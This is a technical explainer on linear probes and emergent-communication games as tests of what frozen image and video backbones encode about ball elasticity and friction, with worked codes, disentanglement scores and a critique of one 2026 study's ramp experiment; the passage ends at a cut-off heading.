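# Linear probes and communication tests as ways of finding structured, reusable information in a representation

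## Two ways of testing what a frozen representation contains

Linear probes and communication tests are two methods for finding out what a trained neural network has encoded in its activations. Both leave the network unchanged and train something small on top of it. A linear probe trains a linear classifier or regression to predict a labelled property of the input, such as how bouncy a ball in a video is. A communication test trains a sender network, which turns the activations into a message of a few symbols, and a receiver network, which must solve a task from messages alone.

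A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer outputs a vector, or list of numbers, called its activations. The representation being tested is the vector that a trained network produces for an input at whichever layer a researcher picks. Researchers often build new systems on the representations from a large pretrained network, which is then called a backbone. One example is DINOv2, which was trained on still images and whose small version turns each video frame into 384 numbers. Another is V-JEPA 2, which was trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It processes many frames together and produces 1,024 numbers for each of a series of moments. Both networks learned without human labels, including any for elasticity or friction, and looking at the numbers doesn't reveal whether they encode such properties.

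The backbone stays frozen during both tests, meaning its weights do not change. If they did, the backbone would learn the property from the test's labels, and the score would reflect this new training instead of the original representation.

Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, contrasts the two methods in a study of what image and video backbones encode about physics. On this account, a linear probe tests whether information is present in a representation, while communication tests whether the information can take on a compositional, reusable form. (A message is compositional if its meaning is built from the meanings of its parts, as with "red square".) Whether this is true depends on what "present" and "reusable" mean and on how much each test itself contributes to the result.

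### The linear probe

Take 240 videos of balls with five levels of elasticity, and let h be the representation of one video. The probe computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a table of weights with one row per level and one column per activation, and b is a list of five constants, one per level. To compute a level's score, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching weight in that level's row, sums the results, and adds the level's constant. The softmax function turns the five scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With 384 activations and five levels, the probe has 5 × 384 + 5 = 1,925 adjustable numbers.

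Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct level, averaged over the training videos. The error signal stops at h, so it doesn't change the backbone. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) points out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The score is the probe's accuracy on videos kept out of training. For a continuous property, researchers drop the softmax and fit Wh + b directly to the property's value. The usual score is then R², the share of variance explained, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

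The probe is deliberately restricted to weighted sums. A weighted sum can pick out a direction in the space of activations but cannot combine activations in more complex ways, so the backbone must already have done most of the processing needed to make the property readable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a good score from a more powerful probe may mean only that the probe itself computed the property. A linear probe reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, because its 1,925 weights can memorise a good deal about 240 videos. Its score means little without a baseline, such as the score of the same probe on an untrained network or on shuffled labels.

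A probe score is also specific to the setup that produced it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a function of the probe, the probing dataset, the original model and the data that trained the model. Similarly, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the claim that a network represents a feature linearly is well defined only for a stated model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. "DINOv2 encodes friction" is therefore incomplete without the layer, the definition of friction and the dataset.

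Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" for these classifiers in 2016, in work on image recognition. They compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without disturbing it. Belinkov traces the practice to two 2015 studies, by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Several groups then did the same with sentence vectors and translation systems, because performance on a large task such as translation showed that a representation was useful but gave little idea of what was in it.

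### The communication game

The communication test instead comes from signalling games, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) report in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* that these games are by far the most common task in research on emergent languages. A sender gets an object and sends a message to a receiver, which must act correctly on it. The symbols have no meaning at the start and acquire it because training rewards the pair when the receiver succeeds.

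Early simulations used hand-made inputs. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes one by Batali from 1998, in which the sender encoded a binary vector standing for a simple phrase as a string of characters. Lazaridou and colleagues introduced deep networks and photographs in 2017. Their sender received two pictures, one marked as the target, and emitted a single symbol. The receiver got the symbol and the same two pictures in random order, and had to pick the target. This is a referential game. In the other main type, the reconstruction game, the receiver must rebuild the object from the message. Most of this research aimed to explain how languages arise, but Kaszyński used the game to examine a backbone.

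Kaszyński's version is a comparison game in which two videos each show a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing. The balls differ in elasticity and friction, each on a five-level scale. One sender handles each video, and the receiver must determine which ball is more elastic and which has more friction.

The frozen backbone supplies a vector for each of eight frames. A small trainable encoder slides two layers of filters along the time axis and averages the results to produce a single vector of 128 numbers. Two message heads, one for each position in the message, then each compute five scores as weighted sums of these numbers, as a linear probe would, and select one of five symbols. The message therefore has two symbols, and this bottleneck allows only 5 × 5 = 25 different messages.

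The receiver gets both messages in one-hot form, where each symbol is a list of five numbers, with a 1 in the slot of the chosen symbol and 0 elsewhere. The four symbols give 20 numbers, which pass through two hidden layers. One output per property then gives the probability that the first ball has the higher value. The loss is again a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, summed over the two properties.

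Nobody tells the sender what its symbols should mean or gives it the values of elasticity or friction. The labels still shape the messages, because the loss compares the receiver's answers with the true ordering of the balls on each property. Before the game begins, Kaszyński also pretrains the encoder on direct comparison, without messages, for 100 passes through the data. This kind of communication test is therefore supervised, as a probe is, but its labels are comparisons rather than values or classes.

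#### Gradients through a choice of symbol

Gradient-based training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. This fails when the sender chooses the highest-scoring symbol. If a score rises slightly and the same symbol still scores highest, the message does not change, so there is no gradient signal for updating the sender's weights. If another symbol overtakes it, the message changes abruptly.

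The Gumbel-Softmax method, which Jang, Gu and Poole introduced in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), replaces the hard choice with a soft one during training. It starts from an exact recipe for drawing a random symbol. Let π_j be the probability of symbol j. For each symbol, draw u_j evenly between 0 and 1, compute the noise term g_j = −log(−log u_j), and pick the symbol with the largest log π_j + g_j. This procedure selects every symbol with exactly the right probability, and it puts all the randomness in the noise, outside the weights. The method then swaps "pick the largest" for

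softmax((log π + g) / τ)

where τ is a temperature. Suppose that three noisy scores come out as 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 2 the result is a blend of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. At τ = 0.5 it is 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, already close to a single symbol. Every entry in the blend shifts smoothly when a score shifts, so the receiver's error can flow back to the sender. Kaszyński lowers the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 in the course of training. In the common straight-through variant, the receiver gets the hard symbol and only the backward calculation uses the blend.

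The main alternative to Gumbel-Softmax is REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes symbols more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. Each network then learns only from the shared reward, whereas with Gumbel-Softmax, as Bailey and colleagues note, one can regard the sender and receiver as parts of a single large network. In that case, the words "agent" and "language" describe one trained system with a very narrow, discrete bottleneck, which is more like a probe than those words suggest.

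#### Iterated learning

A sender and receiver that always train together can settle on any code that works, including a holistic one, in which each of the 25 messages stands for one combination of elasticity and friction and the individual symbols have no meaning. Iterated learning discourages such codes by periodically introducing new learners. The idea comes from the study of language evolution, and Bailey and colleagues trace it to Kirby's 2001 work. Children hear only part of the human language they are learning, so a regular language is passed on more reliably than a list of exceptions.

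In Kaszyński's game the sender trains with three receivers. Over a run of 400 passes through the data, all three receivers are reset to random weights every 40 passes, while the sender keeps its weights. A new receiver has 25 separate meanings to learn if the code is holistic, but only ten if one position stands for elasticity and the other for friction. In the second case it can also work out combinations it hasn't seen. The receivers learn at three times the sender's rate, so they do more of the adapting than the sender does. The sender's loss therefore falls fastest under a code that new receivers learn quickly.

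Bailey and colleagues give a second reason why the resets may help. A sender and a receiver can overfit to each other's quirks while the code is still forming, and replacing the receiver disrupts this. On either explanation, iterated learning is a pressure that the experimenter applies as part of the test, not a property of the backbone.

### Five claims about information in a representation

A statement such as "the network knows about friction" can mean at least five things: that the information is present, that it is easy to extract, that it is organised into separate parts, that it can be used for new tasks, or that the network itself uses it. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

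**Presence.** The standard measure is mutual information. Entropy, H(y), expresses in bits how uncertain a property y is before anyone has looked; for five equally likely levels it is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. H(y | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation h is known, given unlimited power to work out its consequences. Mutual information is the difference:

I(h; y) = H(y) − H(y | h)

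This is a very weak requirement. Processing cannot add mutual information, so if a backbone computes h from a video x, then I(h; y) ≤ I(x; y). The raw video therefore contains at least as much information about y as any backbone's output. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), define probing as the estimation of mutual information and conclude that the vectors a language model computes for words in context contain the same amount of information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. As long as different sentences yield different vectors, a sufficiently powerful decoder could recover the sentence and work out the property from it. If presence were all that mattered, there would be little reason to probe a good backbone.

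**Ease of extraction.** Alain and Bengio illustrate what mutual information leaves out with a picture of a lion, shown once as an image and once as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but only the image would help someone in the savannah. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the point into a definition. Let V be the set of predictors that a reader is able to use. H_V(y | h) is the lowest average loss, −log of the probability given to the true value, that any predictor in V achieves from h, and H_V(y) is the lowest that one achieves without h. Usable information is

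I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the property. The R² of a linear probe therefore estimates the information usable by a predictor that can only take weighted sums.

Computation can increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues observe that an enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, and that decrypting the messages makes them readable without increasing that mutual information. A backbone similarly makes the information in pixels easier to use. Mutual information is also notoriously hard to estimate for long vectors, whereas Xu and colleagues prove that usable information can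 be estimated reliably from a finite sample when the set of predictors is limited.

Description length is another measure of ease. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov count the bits one party needs to send the labels to another when both already have the representations. Without using the representations, sending labels for 240 videos with five equally likely levels takes about 557 bits. The more regular the relation between representation and label, the fewer bits are needed. In one version of the calculation, a probe trained on the first part of the data encodes the labels of the next part, then trains on both and encodes the part after that. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well uses more bits along the way. Two probes with the same final accuracy can therefore have different description lengths, because the measure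 also includes the effort needed to reach that accuracy.

A linear probe directly tests how easily information can be extracted from a representation. If the probe succeeds, the information must also be present, since a simple probe cannot extract what is not there. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different method might extract it. Kaszyński's statement that probes test whether information is "present" is therefore accurate only if "present" means "available to a weighted sum".

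**Organisation.** A linear probe can recover a property that has no activation of its own. Suppose a representation has two activations, one equal to elasticity plus friction and the other to elasticity minus friction. Half their sum is elasticity and half their difference is friction, so a linear probe recovers both perfectly. But if either activation is deleted, neither property can be recovered exactly. Kaszyński calls a code addressable if one can read or remove a property at a known place without affecting the others, so these two activations are not addressable. In a vector, addressability depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation would put each of these properties on its own axis. Messages suit this question because their positions have fixed boundaries.

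Even so, success in the game does not show that the information is organised into separate properties, because a holistic code can also answer every comparison. Lazaridou and Baroni warn that networks develop a code sufficient for the task and that it is wishful thinking to hope for more. The researcher therefore has to inspect the messages, using scores such as positional disentanglement, which is high when each position carries only one property, and topographic similarity, which is high when similar objects get similar messages. These scores measure the organisation of the message directly, but not that of the representation. A neatly divided message shows that a small encoder, trained under several pressures, could produce such a message from the representation, but the vector itself may still look like the sums and differences above.

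To test reuse, Kaszyński freezes a trained sender and trains a new receiver on a question the sender never faced, such as whether ball A's elasticity exceeds ball B's friction. If the new receiver succeeds, the old messages can serve a new task, so the communication test is direct evidence about reuse only if it includes this step. With probes, the representation is reusable almost by definition, because every new probe starts from it unchanged, but a single elasticity probe can't answer the cross-property question because it has no output for friction. Someone who trains one probe for each property, on comparable scales, could however answer it by comparing the two outputs. The researcher creates those separate outputs by choosing what to label, whereas in the game the message heads supply the slots and training determines what goes into them.

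Neither test shows whether the network itself uses the property. Belinkov identifies the disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation of probing, because the probe is trained on the output of an already trained model and its score does not depend on what the model does with the property. Barez and colleagues add that a representation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Evidence of use requires an intervention inside the network, such as removing the property from the activations and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. Communication tests include a similar intervention, in which the researcher blanks a message position and measures how much the receiver's performance drops. This shows which positions the receiver relies on, but not whether the backbone uses elasticity or friction, because the backbone never receives the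 messages.

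## A worked example: twenty-five objects in three codes

Hand-made codes make it possible to calculate exactly how each test responds to a known structure. Take 25 equally common objects, one for each combination of elasticity e and friction f, where both properties run from 0 to 4. This is the grid from the ramp game without the videos. Now encode the objects in three ways:

- **Code A** sends two symbols, e and f.
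- **Code B** sends two symbols, e + f and e − f, both modulo 5. Modulo 5 means that only the remainder after division by 5 counts, so 7 becomes 2 and −1 becomes 4.
- **Code C** sends one symbol from an alphabet of 25, with symbols assigned to objects arbitrarily.

The object with elasticity 3 and friction 4 becomes "3 4" in code A, "2 4" in code B and perhaps "symbol 17" in code C. Codes A and B are based on two languages with 31 levels per property from *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020).

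Every object has its own message in all three codes. This is less obvious for code B, where the two symbols, s₁ and s₂, add up to 2e. Multiplying by 3 gives 6e, which equals e modulo 5. So e = 3(s₁ + s₂) and, similarly, f = 3(s₁ − s₂), both modulo 5. (This fails with an even number of levels. With four levels, the objects (0, 0) and (2, 2) would both become "0 0".) Since the message always identifies the object, each code carries log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits, with 2.32 bits about elasticity and 2.32 about friction. All three codes therefore contain the same information.

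### Three scores for the structure of messages

Positional disentanglement, or PosDis, comes from Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*. For the symbol s_j at position j, let a₁ be the property about which it carries the most information and a₂ the property in second place. The score is the average over positions of

[I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂)] / H(s_j)

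The first symbol of code A has an entropy of 2.32 bits. It carries 2.32 bits about elasticity and none about friction, so it scores (2.32 − 0) / 2.32 = 1. The second symbol also scores 1, so PosDis is 1.

In code B, the first symbol alone carries no information about elasticity, because for any value of e the five values of f spread the sum evenly over all five symbols. It carries none about friction either, and the same is true of the second symbol. Both gaps are 0 − 0, so PosDis is 0. In code C, the single symbol carries 2.32 bits about each property, so its gap is also zero. PosDis therefore gives the same score to a code whose positions are uninformative individually and to a code whose only position fully identifies both properties.

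Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or BosDis, ignores order. Chaabouni and colleagues designed it for languages in which word order makes no difference, as in "dogs and cats" and "cats and dogs". It replaces the symbol at a position with n_k, the number of times symbol k occurs in the message, and averages over the alphabet:

[I(n_k; a₁) − I(n_k; a₂)] / H(n_k)

For code A, BosDis depends on the alphabet. If both positions use the digits 0 to 4, "3 4" and "4 3" have the same counts, so the counts don't show which number is the elasticity, and BosDis is 0. If friction has its own five symbols, BosDis is 1. Codes B and C score 0 with either alphabet.

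Topographic similarity, or TopSim, measures how closely the distances between objects match the distances between their messages. One computes both distances for each of the 300 pairs of the 25 objects, then takes their Spearman correlation, which is the correlation between the two rankings. Chaabouni and colleagues base the distance between objects on how many property values they share. Their distance between messages is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For two-symbol messages, this equals the Hamming distance, the number of positions that differ. Kaszyński also uses Hamming distance for messages but uses Manhattan distance for objects, which is the difference in elasticity plus the difference in friction.

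| | PosDis | BosDis | TopSim, counting differing properties | TopSim, Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 1 | 1 (separate alphabets) or 0 (shared alphabet) | 1 | 0.61 |
| Code B | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| Code C | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

With Manhattan distance, even code A reaches only 0.61. Elasticities 0 and 4 are four times as far apart as 0 and 1, but the Hamming distance between their symbols is 1 in both cases. So when the scale is ordered and the symbols are not, a TopSim well below 1 doesn't indicate a flaw in the code. Code B scores below zero because two objects that share one property always differ in both symbols. In code C, all messages are equally far apart, so no correlation can be computed.

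The scores also differ for codes that are regular in different ways. Chaabouni and colleagues show this with three miniature languages that describe two properties, each with four values, in three-symbol messages. One language uses two symbols for the first property and one for the second. Its PosDis is 1, but its TopSim is 0.82 and its BosDis is 0.42. Another has separate symbols for the two properties but lets their order vary, which gives a BosDis of 1 and a PosDis of 0.43. Among the codes their trained networks developed, the rank correlation between TopSim and PosDis was only 0.08.

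All three scores depend on which properties the researcher lists. If the labels were e + f and e − f modulo 5 instead of elasticity and friction, code B would have a PosDis of 1 and code A's would drop to 0. The information and the messages would be unchanged.

One could also argue that code B is compositional, because a fixed rule recovers the meaning from the parts. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi take this view in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020). They call a code trivially compositional if the meaning of a message is just the overlap of its parts' meanings, as in "blue circle", and non-trivially compositional if the rule is more complex. They tested seven measures on nine hand-made codes. Most of the measures, including PosDis, BosDis and TopSim, gave low scores to mixed codes like B.

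The exception was tree reconstruction error, which fits a vector to each property value, learns a rule for combining the vectors, and measures how closely the result matches the real message. This resembles a probe that predicts messages from properties, and it shares a weakness with probes. When Korbak and colleagues used a two-layer network as the combining rule, random and holistic codes also scored well.

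### Positions that carry very little

Kaszyński credits PosDis to Chaabouni and colleagues, who divide the gap by the symbol's entropy, H(s_j). Kaszyński instead divides it by I(s_j; a₁) + ε, the largest mutual information plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Codes A, B and C score 1, 0 and 0 under both versions, but the scores can differ greatly when a position carries little information about any listed property.

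Suppose a position mostly tracks the colour of the ball, which varies at random in the ramp videos. Its five symbols occur equally often, so its entropy is 2.32 bits, and it happens to carry 0.04 bits about elasticity and 0.01 about friction. Dividing the difference, 0.03 bits, by the entropy gives about 0.01. Kaszyński's version divides it by the largest mutual information, 0.04 bits, and gives 0.75. It therefore measures how unevenly a position's information is split between the two properties, regardless of how much information there is.

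Values this small arise by chance, because estimates of mutual information from a finite sample are biased upwards. With 300 videos and five equally common symbols, a position unrelated to both properties will appear to carry about 0.04 bits about each. Its score will average roughly 0.3 in Kaszyński's version and less than 0.01 in the original. Near-empty positions also occur in practice. In Kaszyński's experiment with a version of the ramp game where four senders share the frames of each video, one sender saw the ball only before it moved and conveyed almost no information.

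A position that always has the same symbol shows the opposite pattern. It has zero entropy, so Chaabouni and colleagues leave it out, while Kaszyński's formula gives it 0 and includes it in the average. If the first symbol is e and the second never changes, PosDis is 1 in the original version and 0.5 in Kaszyński's.

Neither version measures whether the message covers every property. A code that sends e twice and omits friction scores 1 on both. Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2023) make this objection to PosDis in *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations*, and propose returning to the measure that inspired it, the mutual information gap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) defined that measure in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each property, they subtract the information in the second most informative position from the information in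 the most informative one and divide by the property's entropy. They then average the results over all properties.

The code that sends e twice now scores 0, because its two positions tie on elasticity and carry nothing about friction. But the mutual information gap can also mislead. If we add a second, constant symbol to code C, the first position carries all the information about both elasticity and friction and the second carries none, so this holistic code scores 1. Denamganaï and colleagues recommend using the two measures together, which would catch both cases.

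### A linear probe on the symbols

To apply a linear probe to these codes, write each symbol in one-hot form, which gives 10 numbers for codes A and B and 25 for code C. A weighted sum of one-hot symbols simply looks up one weight for each symbol and adds them. For a two-symbol message, the probe's score for elasticity level k is therefore

S_k = u_k(s₁) + v_k(s₂)

where u_k and v_k are lists of five weights each, with the probe's constant included in u_k. The probe picks the level with the highest score.

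For code A, a probe with u_k(s₁) = 1 when s₁ = k and all other weights equal to 0 always predicts elasticity correctly. The same method works for friction, using the second symbol.

For code B, no choice of weights gets all 25 objects right. To see this, suppose that some choice did. Then for every object, the score of the correct level e would be higher than the score of the next level, e + 1 (modulo 5). Now add up the scores of the correct levels over all 25 objects:

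Σ u_e(e + f) + Σ v_e(e − f)

For a fixed e, as f runs from 0 to 4, e + f takes each of the five symbol values exactly once, and so does e − f. The total therefore includes every weight in every list exactly once. Call it T. Next, add up the scores of the shifted levels:

Σ u_{e+1}(e + f) + Σ v_{e+1}(e − f)

For each e, the sum again runs through all five symbols, and as e runs from 0 to 4, e + 1 also covers every level once, so this total is also T. But if the correct level had scored highest on every object, its total would have to be larger than this one. The assumption is therefore false, and the same argument rules out a perfect readout of friction.

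The probe learns nothing about elasticity from training on all 25 objects. Each symbol of code B occurs equally often with every level of elasticity, so the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero. Because the training problem is convex, no other weights give a lower loss, so the best the probe can do is assign each level a probability of one fifth. The message contains 2.32 bits about elasticity, but a linear predictor can't use any of them. Some weights would classify more than five of the 25 objects correctly, but only with a higher cross-entropy loss.

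A readout that can combine symbols, such as the receiver in Kaszyński's game, could in principle learn to answer every comparison from code B.

The wrap-around at 5 is what defeats the probe. Mixing the properties is not enough by itself. Suppose that the code sends the ordinary sum, from 0 to 8, and the ordinary difference, from −4 to 4. Korbak and colleagues include a code of this kind and call it rotated. A probe can now use the score

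S_k = k(s₁ + s₂) − k²

Since s₁ + s₂ = 2e, this equals e² − (k − e)², which is highest when k = e. The score is still a sum of one weight per symbol plus a constant, so the probe decodes elasticity perfectly. But PosDis is still 0, because each symbol carries the same 0.68 bits about elasticity as about friction.

Code C is easy for the probe if every symbol has appeared in training. Each object has its own input, so the probe can store the right level in that input's weights. It has then memorised a list of 25 entries, which means its perfect score is not evidence of structure.

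#### Holding out combinations

Testing on new combinations distinguishes memorised entries from rules about the parts. A Latin square is a grid filled with symbols so that each one occurs exactly once in every row and column. The cells containing any one symbol therefore form a test set with one cell per row and one per column. Kaszyński removes five cells from the 5 × 5 grid in this way. With 12 videos per cell, this leaves 240 for training and 60 for testing. Every level of elasticity and friction still appears in four training combinations, so only the pairings are new in the test.

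Suppose the held-out objects are those with e = f. On code A, the probe has learned what each elasticity symbol means from the four training objects that contain it, and it gets all five held-out objects right. On code C, the five held-out symbols never occurred in training. Their inputs were always 0, so their weights stayed at their starting values, and the probe can only guess, with an expected accuracy of one in five.

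On code B, the probe gets all five held-out objects wrong, which is worse than guessing. For example, the held-out object (1, 1) has the message "2 0". In training, the first symbol 2 occurred with every elasticity except 1, so the probe learned to treat it as evidence against elasticity 1, the correct answer. The second symbol 0 occurred only in held-out messages, so its weights were never trained and can't correct this. The same happens with the other four held-out objects.

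Giving the probe an extra input for every pair of symbols would let it memorise code B but would not help with new pairs. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) proves a general version of this for kernel models, which apply a fixed transformation to the input and train only a linear readout. These models can fit any training set, but on test items they can only add up values for the parts and combinations of parts that occurred in training. In code B the elasticity depends on the whole pair, so the probe has no learned value for a new pair. Trained networks can behave differently, and experiments are needed to find out whether compositional codes generalise better in practice.

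### Rotating a continuous code

Backbone representations consist of continuous numbers, so the closest equivalent of mixing symbols is rotating the axes. The earlier pair of activations, elasticity plus friction and elasticity minus friction, is a vector of the two properties with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, apart from scale and sign.

A linear probe reads that pair perfectly, and in fact no rotation changes an ordinary probe's score. If h is the original vector and Q the rotation, the new vector is Qh, and replacing the weights W with WQᵀ gives

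WQᵀQh = Wh

because QᵀQ leaves every vector as it was. The predictions are identical, so R² or accuracy is too. A penalty on the squared size of the weights makes no difference, since rotation preserves it. A lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, does depend on the axes.

Kharitonov and Baroni got a similar result with a trained receiver. They sampled points from a disc and sent each point's two coordinates as symbols on a 100 × 100 grid, using either the original axes or axes turned by 45 degrees. They trained a recurrent network to recover the original coordinates. It learned both codes at about the same speed and had about the same error on new points. They had expected this because a network with a linear output layer can learn any rotation of its targets equally easily.

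A score tied to single coordinates does change. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, describe one called disentanglement, or D, which uses the weights of a trained probe. For each coordinate i, let P_ij be the share of its importance that goes to predicting property j. With two properties, the coordinate's score is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log₂ P_ij

and D is an average of these scores, weighted by how important each coordinate is overall. On the original axes, each coordinate predicts one property, so its shares are 1 and 0 and D is 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each coordinate matters equally for both properties, the shares are ½ and ½, and D is 0. Eastwood and colleagues use just such a linear mixture as an example of a representation that a linear probe reads perfectly and that nonetheless gets the worst possible D. Much smaller rotations also have a large effect: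 if importance is the absolute size of a weight, turning the axes by only 10 degrees lowers D from 1 to 0.39, while R² stays at 1.

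## The ramp experiment: messages about elasticity and friction

In Kaszyński's ramp experiment, networks develop their codes during training. Researchers don't know the structure of these codes in advance, as they would with hand-made codes, so they have to infer it from scores, interventions and how the messages perform in new tasks.

The data are 300 short simulated videos in which a ball slides down a 70-degree ramp and bounces on flat ground. Friction affects how fast it slides, and elasticity affects how high it bounces. Both properties take the values 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The lighting, the starting position and the ball's colour vary at random. The frozen backbone is DINOv2.

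In the basic version of the comparison game, which Kaszyński calls the two-agent version, each video has one sender and each message has two symbols. If a position in the message almost always uses the same symbol, an extra term in the loss rewards variety.

The main score is the share of pairs from the five held-out combinations for which the receiver gets both comparisons right. Guessing gives 25%. The direct comparison model from the encoder's pretraining gets about 90% without messages.

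### Results with one sender per video

Kaszyński counts a run as compositional if its PosDis is above 0.4, and 43 of 80 runs (54%) were. The exact threshold matters little, because the scores cluster above 0.4 or below 0.3. In the compositional runs, the first position mostly carried elasticity and the second mostly friction. In the other 37 runs, both positions carried both properties about equally. Those runs used the alphabet as fully as the compositional ones, so the difference was not due to senders using fewer symbols.

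The compositional runs got 79.3% of the held-out pairs right and the others 75.9%. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011). Across runs, the correlation between PosDis and held-out accuracy was 0.43, so PosDis accounts for about 18% of the variation in accuracy.

A control with a single symbol from an alphabet of 25 still reached 71.2% accuracy, far above guessing, even though a single symbol has no parts to recombine. This is probably because the task only requires comparing balls. A sender that was not trained on a ball with elasticity 0.7 and friction 0.9 can reuse the symbol for a similar ball, and most comparisons will still be correct. High held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence of composition in this game.

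The held-out test is also fairly easy because training includes 20 of the 25 combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that readouts trained on pretrained image features got better at unseen combinations as the variety of training combinations grew.

Kaszyński also removed or replaced parts of the training procedure:

| Condition | Compositional runs | Held-out accuracy |
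|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, receiver resets, 400 passes | 54% | 76.7% |
| The same with 200 passes | 40% | 74.5% |
| No iterated learning | 20% | 77.7% |
| LazImpa | 0% | 70.3% |
| One symbol from an alphabet of 25 | 0% | 71.2% |
| Four senders per video | 100% | 98.3% |

LazImpa, a method that Rita and colleagues published in 2020, combines a penalty on the sender's use of varied symbols with receivers that must answer after each symbol. It is meant to produce efficient messages rather than compositional ones. In these experiments, the resets in iterated learning make compositional codes more common but are not strictly necessary, since a fifth of the runs without iterated learning were compositional too. This contradicts Kaszyński's conclusion, drawn from LazImpa's failure, that iterated learning is necessary.

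The resets also did not improve average accuracy on held-out combinations. Kaszyński's ablation table gives 79.3% for the full procedure, but this averages only the 43 compositional runs. A separate table gives 76.7% for all 80 runs, and averaging the two groups gives 77.7%. Neither of the last two figures is higher than the 77.7% without iterated learning. Iterated learning did change how the messages were organised, and it reduced overfitting. Without it, accuracy was 93.6% on the training combinations, almost 16 points above the held-out figure.

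Accuracy also depends on the backbone. When Kaszyński replaced DINOv2 with a small four-layer image network, accuracy was 60.6% on elasticity and at chance on friction.

#### A third property

The division into one position per property did not carry over when Kaszyński added a third message position and a third property, damping, which gradually slows the ball. Damping was the easiest property to extract, and all three positions carried more information about it, on average, than about elasticity or friction. The averages for damping were 0.53, 0.57 and 0.66, while no position averaged more than 0.34 for elasticity or 0.28 for friction.

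PosDis does not detect this problem, just as it does not detect the problem with the code that sends elasticity twice. Kaszyński's formula gives about 0.48 for these averages, which would count as compositional even though no position is dedicated to elasticity or friction.

### Comparisons as labels

Kaszyński writes that the agents "received no property labels". It is true that they received no numerical values, but the loss uses the true order of the two balls on each property. With enough of these comparisons, one could sort the training videos into the five levels of each property.

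Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, treat this kind of information as a form of weak supervision, which they call rank pairing. They study models that generate images from a list of hidden coordinates. The model is trained to reproduce pairs of images, each with a label showing which image has more of some factor, such as size. The image with more of that factor must also have the higher value of one chosen coordinate. They prove that if the model matches the data perfectly, the factor depends only on its chosen coordinate. If every factor has such comparisons, each coordinate must control exactly one factor, because changing it cannot affect factors that depend only on other coordinates.

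In the ramp game, each property has its own comparisons, but the loss doesn't tie a property to a message position. The receiver gets the whole message and can combine the symbols in any way. The guarantee from Shu and colleagues therefore doesn't apply, which is consistent with 37 of the 80 runs producing mixed codes. The labels determine that elasticity and friction are the properties to communicate, but their separation into positions is unsupervised.

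### Blanking positions and asking a new question

To test whether the positions work independently, Kaszyński froze a sender with a PosDis of 0.753 and trained new receivers on the cross-property question of whether ball A's elasticity exceeds ball B's friction. The receivers were right on 93.8% of held-out pairs. Kaszyński then blanked one position at a time by replacing its symbol with zeros.

| Blanked position | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
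|---|---|
| Elasticity of ball A | 14.7 |
| Friction of ball A | 0.4 |
| Elasticity of ball B | 2.9 |
| Friction of ball B | 15.2 |

A drop of 15 points may look modest for the loss of half the relevant information, but it is about as large as one could expect. Suppose a receiver knows ball B's friction and nothing about ball A. If the friction is 0.1, "yes" is always right, and if it is 0.9, "no" is always right, leaving ties aside. At 0.3 or 0.7 the better answer is right three times out of four, and at 0.5 it is right half the time. The average is

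(1 + ¾ + ½ + ¾ + 1) / 5 = 80%

Blanking either relevant position reduced accuracy to about 79%, so the receivers lost nearly all the information they had been using about that property. Blanking the irrelevant positions had little effect. This is good evidence that this sender's messages are addressable.

By the same calculation, the 93.8% should be compared with 80%, the baseline for a receiver that reads only one of the two properties, rather than with the 50% expected from guessing.

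#### How far the messages can be reused

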